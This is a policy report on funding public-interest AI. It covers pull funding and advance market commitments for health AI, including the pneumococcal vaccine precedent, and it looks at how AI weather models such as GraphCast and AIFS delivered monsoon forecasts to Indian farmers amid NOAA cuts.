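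They wrote in August 2025, a month before Apertus came out, that public models were going unused. Apertus has since found some users, mainly organisations that have sensitive documents, need to know what a model was trained on or work in languages that companies neglect. For a government with such a mission, SEA-LION's approach of adapting an existing model is usually the better place to start, because it costs far less than training a new one. Training from scratch makes more sense for a group of countries that can share the bill, provided they also pay for the computing time to correct mistakes and release the next version.

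## The case for paying for results in health

Switzerland paid for the Apertus team's computing before anyone knew how good the model would be. Economists call this push funding, and most research grants work the same way. With pull funding, the funder promises to pay for a specified result and lets anyone try. If nobody succeeds, the funder keeps its money. Supporters of pull funding care little whether a frontier firm, a national laboratory or a university does the work, because they doubt officials can pick the right builder in advance.

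The simplest kind of pull funding is a prize, a fixed sum for whoever meets the target. An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product, or to top up the price that poor buyers pay, if the product meets a published standard. Unlike a prize winner, the seller earns money only as people use the product.

*AI Philanthropy Should Buy the Breakthroughs Markets Won't* (2026), from the Center for Global Development (CGD), argues that pull funding works well when funders know what they need but not who can best supply it. The writer directs the Market Shaping Accelerator, which designs such schemes and is looking for people to fund them, and so has an interest in the argument.

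### How much a sponsor has to promise

A private builder will go ahead only if it expects to earn back what it spends on development:

q × N × (p + s) ≥ C

Here q is the chance of success, N is the number of uses, p is the price users pay, s is the sponsor's top-up per use and C is the development cost. The formula leaves out the cost of running the product.

Suppose a company could develop software that reads chest X-rays for $40 million, with a 50 percent chance of success. If the software works, the company expects 100 million uses, and clinics can pay $0.10 for each. Without a sponsor, its expected revenue is 0.5 × 100 million × $0.10, or $5 million, so it drops the idea. To break even it needs $0.80 per use, so a sponsor has to add $0.70. The sponsor pays $70 million if the software works and nothing if it fails, for an expected cost of $35 million.

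A funder that paid the $40 million in advance and collected the clinics' fees would also spend $35 million on average. Pull funding is no cheaper in this example, but it puts the risk of failure on the company, which probably knows better than the sponsor how likely failure is. A company that privately put its chances of success at 20 percent would turn down the $0.70 offer but might accept a grant.

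The top-up depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Top-up per use | Sponsor pays on success | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.70 | $70 million | $35 million |
| Chance of success is 25 percent | $1.50 | $150 million | $37.5 million |
| Only 50 million uses | $1.50 | $75 million | $37.5 million |
| Each use costs the company $0.05 to run | $0.75 | $75 million | $37.5 million |
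| Two equally good companies compete and share the market if both succeed | $0.97 | $97 million | $72.5 million |

A second company raises the chance of at least one working product from 50 to 75 percent, but it more than doubles the average payment because the sponsor has to cover two companies' development costs. Real companies would ask for more than any of these figures because their investors want a profit and have to wait years for it.

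The promise must also bind the sponsor. Otherwise the company would fear being forced to lower its price, just as a firm that builds an assistant for benefit claims would.

### The pneumococcal vaccine

The main precedent is a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed advance market commitments in 2004 for diseases such as malaria. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to try the idea on pneumococcus, which was then killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. The foundation pledged only $50 million of the total.

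Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) describe the scheme in *Advance Market Commitments*. Companies competed for ten-year contracts to supply 73 poorer countries at no more than $3.50 a dose. Each company's share of the fund depended on how much of the estimated need of 200 million doses a year it promised to supply. In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, or 15 percent of the need, which entitled each to $225 million. They received it as an extra $3.50 a dose on roughly the first fifth of their supply.

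The designers tied the money to capacity because, with a plain subsidy per dose, a single supplier could build a small factory and still collect the whole fund, only more slowly. Software has less of this problem because a company can copy it at almost no cost, although a chatbot still needs chips for every answer.

By 2020 the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. At the initial prices, each healthy year of life saved cost about $83, which is very good value. But nobody knows how many of those children would have received the vaccine anyway. Kremer and colleagues compare it with the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment and took almost five years longer for coverage in poorer countries to match the global rate. At that slower pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. The comparison suggests that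 the commitment sped up the rollout, but the two vaccines differ in other ways, and all three economists helped to design the scheme.

A more cautious evaluation, published by Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, found that the commitment probably raised coverage but found no evidence that it sped up research on new vaccines. Price competition was weak, and there were serious shortages in the first three or four years.

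The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) is much more critical. Its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) notes that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, so poor countries needed money to buy it rather than new science. Pfizer and GSK received 82 percent of the fund, while the Serum Institute of India, the first manufacturer from a developing country, got 5 percent, and only in 2020. MSF estimates that shortages left 26 million children born without access to the vaccine, and it blames forecasts that were too low. The Gavi evaluation says the forecasts tended to be too high, so the cause of the shortages is less clear than MSF suggests.

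MSF also thinks the price was too high and wants sponsors to demand information about manufacturers' costs. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less, because both stayed when the price fell to $2.90. But they argue that sponsors should err on the side of paying more. They calculate that $3.50 was a better price than $2 if there was even a 4 percent risk that the companies would refuse the lower price, though the 4 percent figure depends heavily on their assumptions. Asking for cost information would still have been sensible, since it could have reduced the uncertainty that justified the generous price.

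The vaccine was nearly finished when the donors made their promise, so the scheme is good evidence that pull funding can get an existing product to poor people, but weak evidence that it can lead to an invention.

### X-rays, antibiotics and clinic assistants

Software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis is in a similar position to the vaccine. Several companies sell it, and it is most useful in clinics that have an X-ray machine but no radiologist. The World Health Organization has recommended it for adults since 2021. In a study published that year, researchers tested five programs on X-rays of nearly 24,000 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. All five did better than the radiologists, and they could have halved the number of laboratory tests while finding more than 90 percent of cases. Wellcome, a British health foundation, funded a randomised trial in Malawi of adults with a cough. Those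 who got an HIV test and an X-ray read by software started tuberculosis treatment after a median of one day, compared with 11 days under usual care.

Countries often buy such equipment with grants from the Global Fund, which pays for work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. The Gates Foundation has pledged $912 million to the Global Fund for 2026–2028, according to Pharmaceutical Technology, though most of that will go on other things. A top-up for each X-ray would be easy to administer, but it would reward companies for screening healthy people. Paying for each patient who starts treatment would be closer to the real aim, but the company's income would then depend on laboratories and nurses that it doesn't control, so it would ask for a higher price.

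Antibiotics are a poor fit for payment per use, because doctors save new ones for infections that resist the old ones. That makes N small and s very large. Payment per use also gives the seller a reason to encourage overuse. AI may lower C by making the search for new antibiotics cheaper. In 2020 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a model on about 2,300 molecules, used it to search more than 100 million others, and found several promising candidates. But a promising molecule still needs years of costly trials.

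England has a pull scheme that avoids the problem. Since 2022 the health service has paid a fixed annual fee of up to £10 million for each of two antibiotics, however many patients receive them. Both drugs already existed, so the scheme also provides little evidence about whether pull funding leads to new inventions. Wellcome has mostly used push funding. In 2024 it pledged $100 million to a $300 million research programme with the Gates Foundation and Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation. The programme covers drug resistance among other subjects and is not limited to AI.

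It is harder to decide what a sponsor should pay for when the product is an AI assistant for clinic staff. OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, studied 39,849 patient visits in 2025. Doctors who reviewed the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among staff who had an AI assistant checking their decisions. The share of patients who later said they were not feeling better was 3.8 percent in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. A sponsor would have paid for this result if the contract rewarded fewer errors, but not if it rewarded better patient health.

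### Who is paying now

Most of the recent money for health AI is push funding. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation promised at least $1 billion for AI over two years, with 40 percent for health care, 40 percent for education, 10 percent for agriculture and 10 percent for basics such as language datasets (allAfrica, *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI*, 2026). The health share comes to about $200 million a year, roughly 2 percent of the $9 billion the foundation plans to pay out annually (Gates Foundation, 2026).

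The foundation also works directly with AI companies. Its $50 million Horizon1000 project with OpenAI started in Rwanda, which has one health worker per 1,000 people, a quarter of the recommended number (Fortune, 2026). iAfrica reports a target of 1,000 clinics in several African countries by 2028, which allows at most $50,000 per clinic. A larger deal with Anthropic is worth $200 million over four years, but Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's part consists of credits for using Claude and help from its technical staff.

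Britain has made a similar arrangement for biosecurity. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government will contribute £100 million and the two companies will provide as much as £200 million in credits and model access. In all these deals, the funders chose the builder first.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that governs OpenAI, pays for data instead. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets, arguing that no single institution has enough reason to pay for them. The largest reported grant, $40 million (ABC7, *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research*, 2026), goes to the University of North Carolina, whose researchers will measure how patients' immune systems respond to targets on hundreds of tumours. Another project will try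 to acquire and publish the regulatory files of failed drugs, which companies usually keep secret.

Much more money may be coming. CGD expects the AI boom to produce between $37 billion and $100 billion a year in donations over the next few years. Vota (2026) calculates in *A Tsunami of AI Philanthropy Money Is Coming. Are You Ready?* that paying out 5 percent of three large pools of new wealth would provide about $17 billion a year. Both figures are guesses about how rich people will behave, and the wealth could shrink if AI companies lose value.

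Some of the money could go to pull funding, which pays for results. The Market Shaping Accelerator has designed seven schemes worth $10 billion to $12 billion in total, including $60 million for a test that detects blood infections in newborns. None of them requires an AI tool, but AI could help someone win the funding. For example, one prize would pay $30 million to $50 million for showing that an existing drug works against a neglected disease, whether a chemist or an AI model identified the drug.

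### AlphaFold and MeditronFO

Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the public Protein Data Bank and tested it in a contest called CASP. CASP's organisers ask teams to predict the shapes of proteins that experimenters have worked out but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 won by a wide margin. Supporters of pull funding can point to this success, but CASP offered no prize money, so AlphaFold is better evidence for open data and a fair test than for cash rewards. Mahajan and Trefethen draw a similar lesson. One of their grants pays for data on how the body absorbs drugs and for blind competitions to predict it.

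AlphaFold also shows that when a funder lets the winner own the result, the winner can restrict its use. DeepMind published the code of its 2020 version and gave away millions of predictions, but it restricted the trained parameters of AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, to non-commercial use. The public had paid for the training data without attaching conditions. A pull contract could require a free licence as part of the result.

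For MeditronFO, a team at EPFL wrote a recipe for turning general models into medical ones and published the data, code and weights. A Swiss public grant and free computing time on the Alps supercomputer supported the work. Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) tested the models on five medical benchmarks in *MeditronFO*.

| Model | Average on five medical benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 48.35 |
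| Apertus after MeditronFO training | 54.56 |
| Gemma 3 after MeditronFO training | 58.65 |
| MedGemma, Google's own medical version of Gemma 3 | 63.75 |

The training closed 40 percent of the gap between Apertus and MedGemma. The same training produced a better result with Google's Gemma 3, so part of the remaining gap comes from the general model that was trained. MeditronFO also depends on a company, because an open-weight OpenAI model wrote its synthetic questions and the answers it learned from. The team says its models are not intended for clinical use, and it has no evidence about patients.

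### When the result is hard to write down

The MeditronFO tests show how hard it would be to write a contract that pays for results from a medical assistant. On HealthBench, which scores written answers against doctors' checklists, the Gemma version of MeditronFO beat MedGemma by 1.4 points. But longer answers tend to meet more checklist items, and MeditronFO lost by 2.2 points after scores were adjusted for length. A sponsor that had promised $50 million to the better model would have paid a different winner depending on whether the contract adjusted for length.

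Asking doctors to judge doesn't remove the problem. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues measured how much clinicians agreed about which of two answers was safer. Agreement was 0.306, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts often disagree about safety, which is what a health ministry would most want to pay for.

Builders also have a reason to neglect whatever the contract leaves out. Medical training made the large Apertus model better at medical questions, but its score for following instructions dropped by at least 17.6 points, and a clinic needs both skills. Companies may lobby over the contract's wording, too. Kremer and colleagues warn that firms with a product close to market will push for specifications that include their own approach and exclude their rivals'.

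Some valuable work can't be reduced to a target. CGD's *New AI Philanthropy Should Fund Country Health Partnerships, Not Just Interventions* argues that new donors would do more good by supporting countries' health systems. A September 2026 CGD essay describes the damage from cuts to the Demographic and Health Surveys, which record births, deaths and illness in poor countries. These surveys are push-funded, but a sponsor that wanted to pay for fewer child deaths would need them to count the deaths.

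A reasonable compromise is to fund the early work in advance and pay for results later. The Agency Fund's *Agency Fund Accelerator* describes a year-long programme, run with OpenAI and CGD, in which eight non-profits built and tested AI tools in live health, farming and education services. Before a sponsor promises millions for results, trials like these could show which ones it can measure.

### After the money stops

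A prize gives the winner no reason to maintain the product. X-ray software needs updates when clinics buy new machines, and an AI clinic assistant needs them when treatment guidelines change. An advance market commitment is better because the seller keeps earning only if people keep using the product. The pneumococcal contracts also require manufacturers to supply the vaccine until 2029, after most of the subsidy has run out.

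The price still has to cover the running cost once the top-up ends. If reading an X-ray costs the company $0.15 and clinics pay $0.10, the company loses $0.05 on each one and will probably stop. MSF is similarly concerned that countries that become too rich for Gavi's support may be unable to afford even the basic price of vaccines. A sponsor could hold back part of its payment for later years, or require a company that withdraws to hand over the software.

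Foundations can also withdraw their funding, and voters can't stop them. The Gates Foundation plans to close in 2045. Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, wrote in *Principles guiding our work with AI* (2026) that it supports governments in defining their own priorities, but the foundation itself decided that health should get 40 percent of its AI money. Governments are not always more reliable. Suzman told GeekWire that savings from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*).

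A binding commitment offers some protection, because the sponsor can't withdraw once a company has met the terms. For the pneumococcal vaccine, the World Bank held the donors' money in trust. CGD suggests a permanent "AMC bank" that would do the same for smaller schemes and arrange independent checks of the results. But the bank could only enforce commitments that sponsors had already made. Horizon1000's target date is 2028, and Rwanda's health ministry will need to know who will pay for the assistants after that.

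## Does the market leave a gap? The evidence from weather forecasting

Much of the case for public money rests on the claim that companies leave useful AI unbuilt. Weather is the best field for testing this, because a forecast is close to a pure public good and anyone can check it against the weather that follows. The evidence does not fully support either side. Companies that earn nothing from poor farmers have built some of the world's best forecasting models and given several of them away. But they trained those models on data that governments had paid for, and Indian farmers got a usable forecast only after universities, charities and a ministry did much more work.

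### How the two kinds of forecast work

A physics-based forecast begins with measurements from satellites, balloons, buoys and ground stations. These leave large gaps, so a weather centre combines them with its own latest forecast to estimate temperature, wind, humidity and pressure everywhere. Meteorologists call this estimate an analysis. A supercomputer then divides the atmosphere into boxes, uses the laws of motion and heat to calculate how each box will change over the next few minutes, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the end of the forecast. Small errors in the analysis grow as the forecast proceeds, so centres also run an ensemble, a set of forecasts with slightly different starting points. If 12 of 30 forecasts have rain, the chance of rain is about 40 percent.

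A learned forecast replaces most or all of the equations with a neural network trained on past weather. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. It uses each prediction as input for the next, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. Its grid has about a million points, spaced a quarter of a degree apart. GraphCast has about 37 million parameters, while the large version of Apertus, the Swiss public language model, has nearly 2,000 times as many. The argument that a state can't afford to compete with frontier firms is therefore much weaker for weather than for chatbots.

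A developer needs complete maps of past weather to train such a network, but no set of instruments has ever covered the whole atmosphere. Weather centres fill the gaps with a reanalysis, a consistent reconstruction made by running one modern forecasting system over decades of old measurements. The most widely used is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body supported by 35 countries. Without ERA5, a company would have had to collect the records of many national weather services and build a good physics model to fill the gaps before it could train a network.

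Learned models therefore still depend on physics. ERA5 is produced with a physics model, and every new learned forecast needs a fresh analysis to start from. Running a forecast now takes much less computing, but people still have to collect the observations, for example by launching weather balloons.

### Who built what

*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) describes several leading models and what went into them. AIGFS, the newest model in the table, belongs to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the American agency that includes the National Weather Service.

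| Model | Builder | Training data | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | Google DeepMind | ERA5, 1979–2017 | Public weights |
| NeuralGCM, part physics and part learned | Google Research, with ECMWF | ERA5, 2001–2018, and satellite rainfall | Public weights |
| AIFS | ECMWF | ERA5, 1979–2022, and ECMWF's own analyses | Public weights |
| FuXi-S2S | Researchers in China | ERA5, 1950–2016 | Some past forecasts only |
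| AIGFS | NOAA, starting from GraphCast | GraphCast's data and NOAA's own analyses | Public forecasts |

The companies were ahead at first, but ECMWF put AIFS into operation in February 2025, less than two years after Google DeepMind published GraphCast. AIFS beats the best physics models on many measures, by up to 20 percent, according to the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change*.

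NOAA took a shorter route by adapting GraphCast. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) notes that the agency had already downloaded the model's weights and trained them further on its own analyses from March 2021 to September 2022. This helps because NOAA's analyses differ slightly from the European ones GraphCast learned from. NOAA's AI forecasting system, AIGFS, went into operation in December 2025. The NOAA Science Advisory Board's *Options for framing NOAA weather and water modeling* (2026) concludes that American industry led the change to AI forecasting while federal agencies lagged.

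### How good the forecasts are

In Google DeepMind's own tests, GraphCast was more accurate than the leading physics model on 90 percent of 1,380 measures, according to the Innovation Commission. By NOAA's own figures, reported in insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, a 16-day forecast from its AI model, AIGFS, uses 0.3 percent of the computing that the agency's physics model needs and finishes in about 40 minutes.

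NOAA also runs an AI ensemble of 31 forecasts, which uses 9 percent of the computing of its physics counterpart. The agency says early results show skill extended by 18 to 24 hours, which would make a seven-day forecast about as good as the old six-day one. That would fit a remark by Jacob Carley of NOAA, in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As massive winter storm hits, NWS has been using new AI-powered forecasts* (2026), that the AI products brought gains that normally take five to ten years. But in its announcement, NOAA also calls the AI ensemble's skill "comparable" to that of the old ensemble, which is hard to reconcile with a gain of nearly a day. The gain may apply only to certain measures. A third system, which pools the 31 AI forecasts with 31 physics forecasts, did better than either set alone on most of the main measures.

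Later checks support part of the claim. Shi, Bentley and colleagues found in *Development of Operational Verification Capability* that AIGFS was significantly better than the physics model at predicting geopotential height, a measure of the large pressure patterns that steer the weather. It also reduced the bias in forecasts of temperatures near the ground across the United States. NOAA's standard system for scoring its models did not cover AIGFS until June 2026, six months after the model went into operation.

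AIGFS's best-known weakness is in forecasting hurricanes. It predicts the paths of tropical cyclones more accurately than the physics model, but their strength less accurately. A newer learned model from Google DeepMind did better than the traditional models on both path and strength in the 2025 Atlantic season, so a public agency that builds on a company's older free model may be some way behind the company's best.

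Learned models can do well on average and still fail in one place. *Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil* (2026) compared GraphCast with ECMWF's physics model in four regions and four months. GraphCast did better almost everywhere, but its five-day forecast of geopotential height for southern Brazil in July 2024 scored only 48, where 100 would mean a tie with the physics model. This is a small sample, and the temperature and humidity forecasts for that month were fine. Still, a global average would hide a failure that forecasters in southern Brazil would want to know about.

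### Training objectives as priorities

GraphCast's developers had to choose what the model should be good at, and they wrote the choice down as a formula. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026) gives the full version. In simplified form, training reduces this quantity:

error = average over places, variables and times of [area weight × variable weight × (forecast − actual)²]

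Training a model to minimize squared error has a large effect on its forecasts of extreme weather. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a storm drops 100 mm of rain on a town and a 90 percent chance that it misses. A forecast of 100 mm has an average squared error of 9,000, and a forecast of no rain has one of 1,000. A forecast of 10 mm has the lowest error, 900, even though neither outcome produces 10 mm of rain. A model trained this way learns to predict an average of the possible outcomes, which blurs storms and weakens their peaks.

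*Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) offers some evidence of this blurring. Researchers used AIFS to steer the large-scale patterns in ECMWF's physics model and let the physics fill in the detail. The combination was more accurate than the physics model alone on most measures and kept sharper detail than AIFS alone. Another remedy is to train a model to produce many possible outcomes instead of one average. GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, works this way, but it takes about 100 times as much computing to run as most other learned models.

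The area weight is also a choice, and its simplicity doesn't make it neutral. Grid points crowd together near the poles, so the weight makes every square kilometre count equally. India covers about 0.6 percent of the Earth's surface and has more than a sixth of its people, but under this formula an error over an Indian wheat field counts no more than an equal error over the empty Southern Ocean. A developer could weight places by population or cropland instead. Going too far would be unwise, because the atmosphere is connected and a model that got the Indian Ocean wrong would soon get India wrong too.

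The data can also be more accurate for some places than others. ERA5 underestimates rainfall over north-western India and overestimates it over the south-east, so a model trained on its rainfall data learns those errors. NeuralGCM's developers used satellite rainfall data instead, which has similar but smaller errors over India.

The metric used to compare models can matter as much as the one used to train them. Meteorologists usually score global models on large-scale patterns such as geopotential height, using scores developed mostly for the middle latitudes. But a farmer in Madhya Pradesh needs to know when lasting rains will begin, because a dry spell after an early burst of rain can kill the seed.

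Masiwal and colleagues therefore tested six learned models and ECMWF's physics model on the question farmers ask. They first defined the monsoon's local arrival as the first five-day wet spell that brings the usual amount of rain for the place and has no long dry spell in the following month. Checking for the dry spell would need forecasts a month longer than anyone can make reliably, so they replaced that condition with a date rule that excludes bursts of rain too early in the year. They then compared each model with the simplest forecast, the average arrival date in past years.

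Most of the models beat the calendar for the first 15 days, with errors about two days smaller in the main monsoon region. For 16 to 30 days ahead, most were about as good as the calendar. GraphCast was the only model whose timing errors and false alarms were worse than the calendar's in every test period, although Google DeepMind designed it for ten-day forecasts, so the test was harsh. A ministry choosing a model by its global scores might have picked GraphCast. The monsoon arrives only once a year and most of the models had trained on all but recent years, so the team also ran the open models on 1965–1978. Even so, the sample was too small to rank the models firmly.

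### The 2025 forecasts for Indian farmers

The benchmark was part of a project to send monsoon forecasts to farmers across India. The University of Chicago's Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative led the evaluation with researchers from Berkeley and two Indian institutes. The team chose NeuralGCM and AIFS. It dropped FuXi-S2S because outsiders could not run it on current data, the related model FuXi because it sometimes predicted no monsoon, and GenCast because testing it on many past years would have required too much computing.

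Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, explain why the two models were still not enough. A farmer who has seen no rain by late June knows the season is late, so comparing a forecast with the calendar makes the forecast look better than it is. At about 18 degrees north, the calendar alone gives a 9 percent chance that the rains will start in the week after 26 June. If they have not started by then, the historical records give a 42 percent chance. At longer lead times, the AI models alone did not reliably beat these updated odds, which a farmer could roughly work out for herself.

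The team therefore used a statistical formula to blend the AI models' rainfall forecasts with the updated historical odds, giving more weight for each week ahead to whichever had been more reliable at that range. The team measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated chance and what happened (1 if the rains came, 0 if they did not), so lower is better. If the rains come that week, a forecast of 42 percent scores 0.34 and one of 9 percent scores 0.83. In tests on 2000–2024, the blend improved on the updated odds by about 15 percent one week ahead, and by less at longer ranges. In 2025 it was about 20 percent better than the plain calendar, a weaker baseline that did unusually badly that year.

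The monsoon was unusual that year. It reached Kerala, at India's southern tip, by 24 May, well ahead of schedule, and then stalled for almost three weeks. News reports had encouraged people to expect early rain, but the blended forecast predicted the pause about three weeks in advance. According to the Innovation Commission, no other forecast gave farmers guidance about it.

India's agriculture ministry sent the forecasts by text message to 38.8 million farmers in 13 states and five languages, the news agency IANS reported in *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*. The state of Odisha sent recorded voice messages to about a million more. Precision Development (PxD), a non-profit that advises farmers by phone, tested the wording. Its *2025 Annual Impact Report* (2026) reports that farmers understood a probability better when the message gave it as "20 in 100"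 beside the percentage, and that they preferred short messages with familiar phrases such as "continuous rainy season". The Chicago team sent probabilities rather than advice because farmers differ in how much risk they can take. For example, a 30 percent chance of a false start might be acceptable to a farmer with a second income but ruinous to one without.

AIM for Scale, which the Gates Foundation and the United Arab Emirates fund, paid for part of the project, and the Indian government paid to send the messages. The total was about $0.027 per farmer, or roughly $1 million, including less than half a cent for each text. That is a tenth of the build cost in the invented example at the start, for nearly twice as many farmers. The cost was so low largely because Google, ECMWF and India's weather service had already paid for the models and rainfall records, which the $1 million doesn't include.

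### What the forecasts changed

Government call centres phoned farmers in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar after the forecasts went out, and IANS reports that 31 to 52 percent said they had adjusted their planting decisions. The surveys had no comparison group, and farmers change their plans every year for many reasons. Some may also have given the ministry's callers the answer they seemed to want.

A better test took place in Odisha. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes how the state chose 57 local areas at random to get voice calls as well as texts, while 61 others got texts only. Researchers then interviewed about 1,000 farmers in each group. PxD lists the trial as completed but gives no results. When the results come, they will measure what voice calls add to texts, not what the forecast was worth, because both groups received it.

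The best evidence on the forecast's value comes from an earlier trial. Researchers picked villages at random from 250 in the state of Telangana and gave them a seasonal monsoon forecast from a German institute about 40 days ahead of the rains. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, checks against fifty past years suggest this forecast is right about 73 percent of the time. Farmers whose season was forecast to be longer than they had expected spent 34 percent more on their crops before harvest, and the Innovation Commission reports that food consumption rose by 7 percent. A trial in Maharashtra found no change in behaviour, perhaps because farmers there got up to a hundred messages a month and missed the ones about the weather.

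Michael Kremer, who co-directs the Chicago initiative and sits on PxD's board, says the programme probably earned farmers more than $100 for every dollar the government invested. At the full cost of $0.027 per farmer, that means an average gain of $2.70 for everyone who got a text. If 31 to 52 percent of them acted on it, those farmers would each need to gain about $5 to $9. That is near the bottom of the range from earlier trials, so the claim is plausible, but nobody has yet measured the gains from this programme. If only the government's spending on texts is counted, an average gain of about 50 cents would be enough.

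Aitken and colleagues warn that yields from one season are a poor way to judge a forecast. A cautious farmer who buys drought-tolerant seed because of a forecast may harvest less in a good year, but the seed may still have been sensible insurance against drought. They argue that a change in farmers' decisions is a better sign that a forecast is useful, provided farmers understand it correctly. This is a fair point, but a funder who accepts it loses an easy way to find out that a programme does nothing for incomes. A trial covering several seasons and many villages should be able to measure both decisions and incomes.

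India's weather service has since introduced its own system. According to Outlook Business, a minister said in 2026 that it combines physics models with AI to forecast the monsoon's progress every Wednesday, up to four weeks ahead, with an error of around four days. *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment* describes a plan to extend the approach to 30 countries within two years. Many of those countries lack India's list of farmers' phone numbers and its decades of rain-gauge records, so the cost per farmer will probably be higher.

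### What the companies left undone

The simple theory of public goods did a poor job of predicting whether companies would provide AI weather models. Google gave away GraphCast and NeuralGCM, and Nvidia released FourCastNet, without any sponsor having to promise payment for results. The companies probably wanted scientific prestige, practice on a hard problem and the chance to sell something better later. If a government had paid to train a weather model in 2022 because it assumed that no company would, it would have duplicated work that companies were about to release for free.

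However, the companies left most of the other work to public bodies. Governments paid for the observations and the reanalysis. The open models were available well before the summer of 2025, but Aitken and colleagues write that public forecasts of the monsoon's arrival at that time either gave one date for the whole country or looked only a short way ahead. No company had a good reason to test the models on sowing dates, blend them with Indian rainfall records, try out different wordings or send 38 million free texts. Some firms sell forecasts to agribusinesses or put them in apps with advertising, but a farmer with a basic phone is unlikely to benefit from either.

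The market does leave a gap in weather forecasting, but it is much narrower than the cost of the models suggests, and India closed a large part of it for about $1 million. The lesson for other missions depends on whether they have anything like ERA5. Weather forecasting had forty years of free, consistent global data before any company arrived. Most public missions have no such data, and the Kenyan farm advice services, for example, had to assemble their own.

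Companies may not keep their models free either. Outsiders could test FuXi-S2S only on forecasts its developers had chosen to share, which left three years for a fair comparison. Google DeepMind's agreement with the UK offers British scientists priority access to WeatherNext, which would mean little if anyone could freely download and use the newest version. If companies did close their best models, ECMWF's AIFS would still be available. Weather forecasting is in a stronger position than language modelling because governments kept a capable weather centre running while companies were doing well at the same task.

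### Cuts to American forecasting

The United States has been cutting the part of the system that companies don't supply. NOAA had 12,441 employees at the end of 2024 and 9,984 a year later, according to a count by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, cited in EconoTimes' *NOAA Workforce Fell Nearly 20% in 2025 as Strong El Niño Nears* (2026). The National Weather Service lost about 564 of its 4,369 staff between January and April 2025, and some forecast offices could no longer stay open around the clock. The service has since been hiring hundreds of entry-level staff, according to CBS News' *National Weather Service faces hurricane season with less experienced staff, missing data* (2026), but new recruits can't immediately replace experienced forecasters. The NOAA Science Advisory Board says budget cuts have also depleted the agency's expertise in building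 models.

NOAA also cut weather balloon launches, with the first reductions reported in March 2025 by Pillion (2025) in *NOAA Cuts Weather Balloon Launches Due to Staff Shortages After DOGE Layoffs*. Balloon data matter to both learned and physics-based forecasts, because both start from the same analysis. On a Monday in April 2026, five tornadoes touched down near Kansas City after an afternoon forecast gave no chance of tornadoes. Dineen (2026), in *Why the US may be unprepared for a deadly storm season*, writes that several missed or late balloon launches that morning could have contributed to the error, but that it is hard to establish why a particular forecast fails. The weather service says the performance of its models "shows no evidence of degradation".

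In *NWS resumes normal morning balloon releases at CONUS upper air sites* (2026), the meteorologist Alan Gerard says the evidence that missing balloon data hurt the models is mixed, but that the gaps made it harder for forecasters to analyse the morning's weather and trust the models. The National Weather Service ordered its offices back to the normal schedule from 1 November 2026, and the morning maps filled in at once. Alaska still had serious gaps, which can also harm forecasts for the rest of North America.

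Indian farmers also have a stake in NOAA's budget, although they don't vote for the Congress that decides it. In 2025 the team started its NeuralGCM forecasts from NOAA's analyses, so a worse analysis could have meant a worse forecast for Bihar.

For 2027, the White House requested about $4.54 billion for NOAA, 26 percent less than the $6.17 billion Congress had approved for 2026. It also wanted to close NOAA's research office, whose laboratories helped develop the agency's AI models. *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents* (Gerard, 2026) reports that a Senate draft from November 2026 rejects the closure. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* puts NOAA's funding at $6.2 billion. Congress has not yet passed a final bill, and a temporary law keeps spending at the 2026 rate until 11 December.

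## What dependence on a few suppliers costs a government

Few governments have as good a fallback for language models as AIFS gives weather forecasters. A handful of American companies sell the strongest language models, and relying on one of them may harm a public service in several ways.

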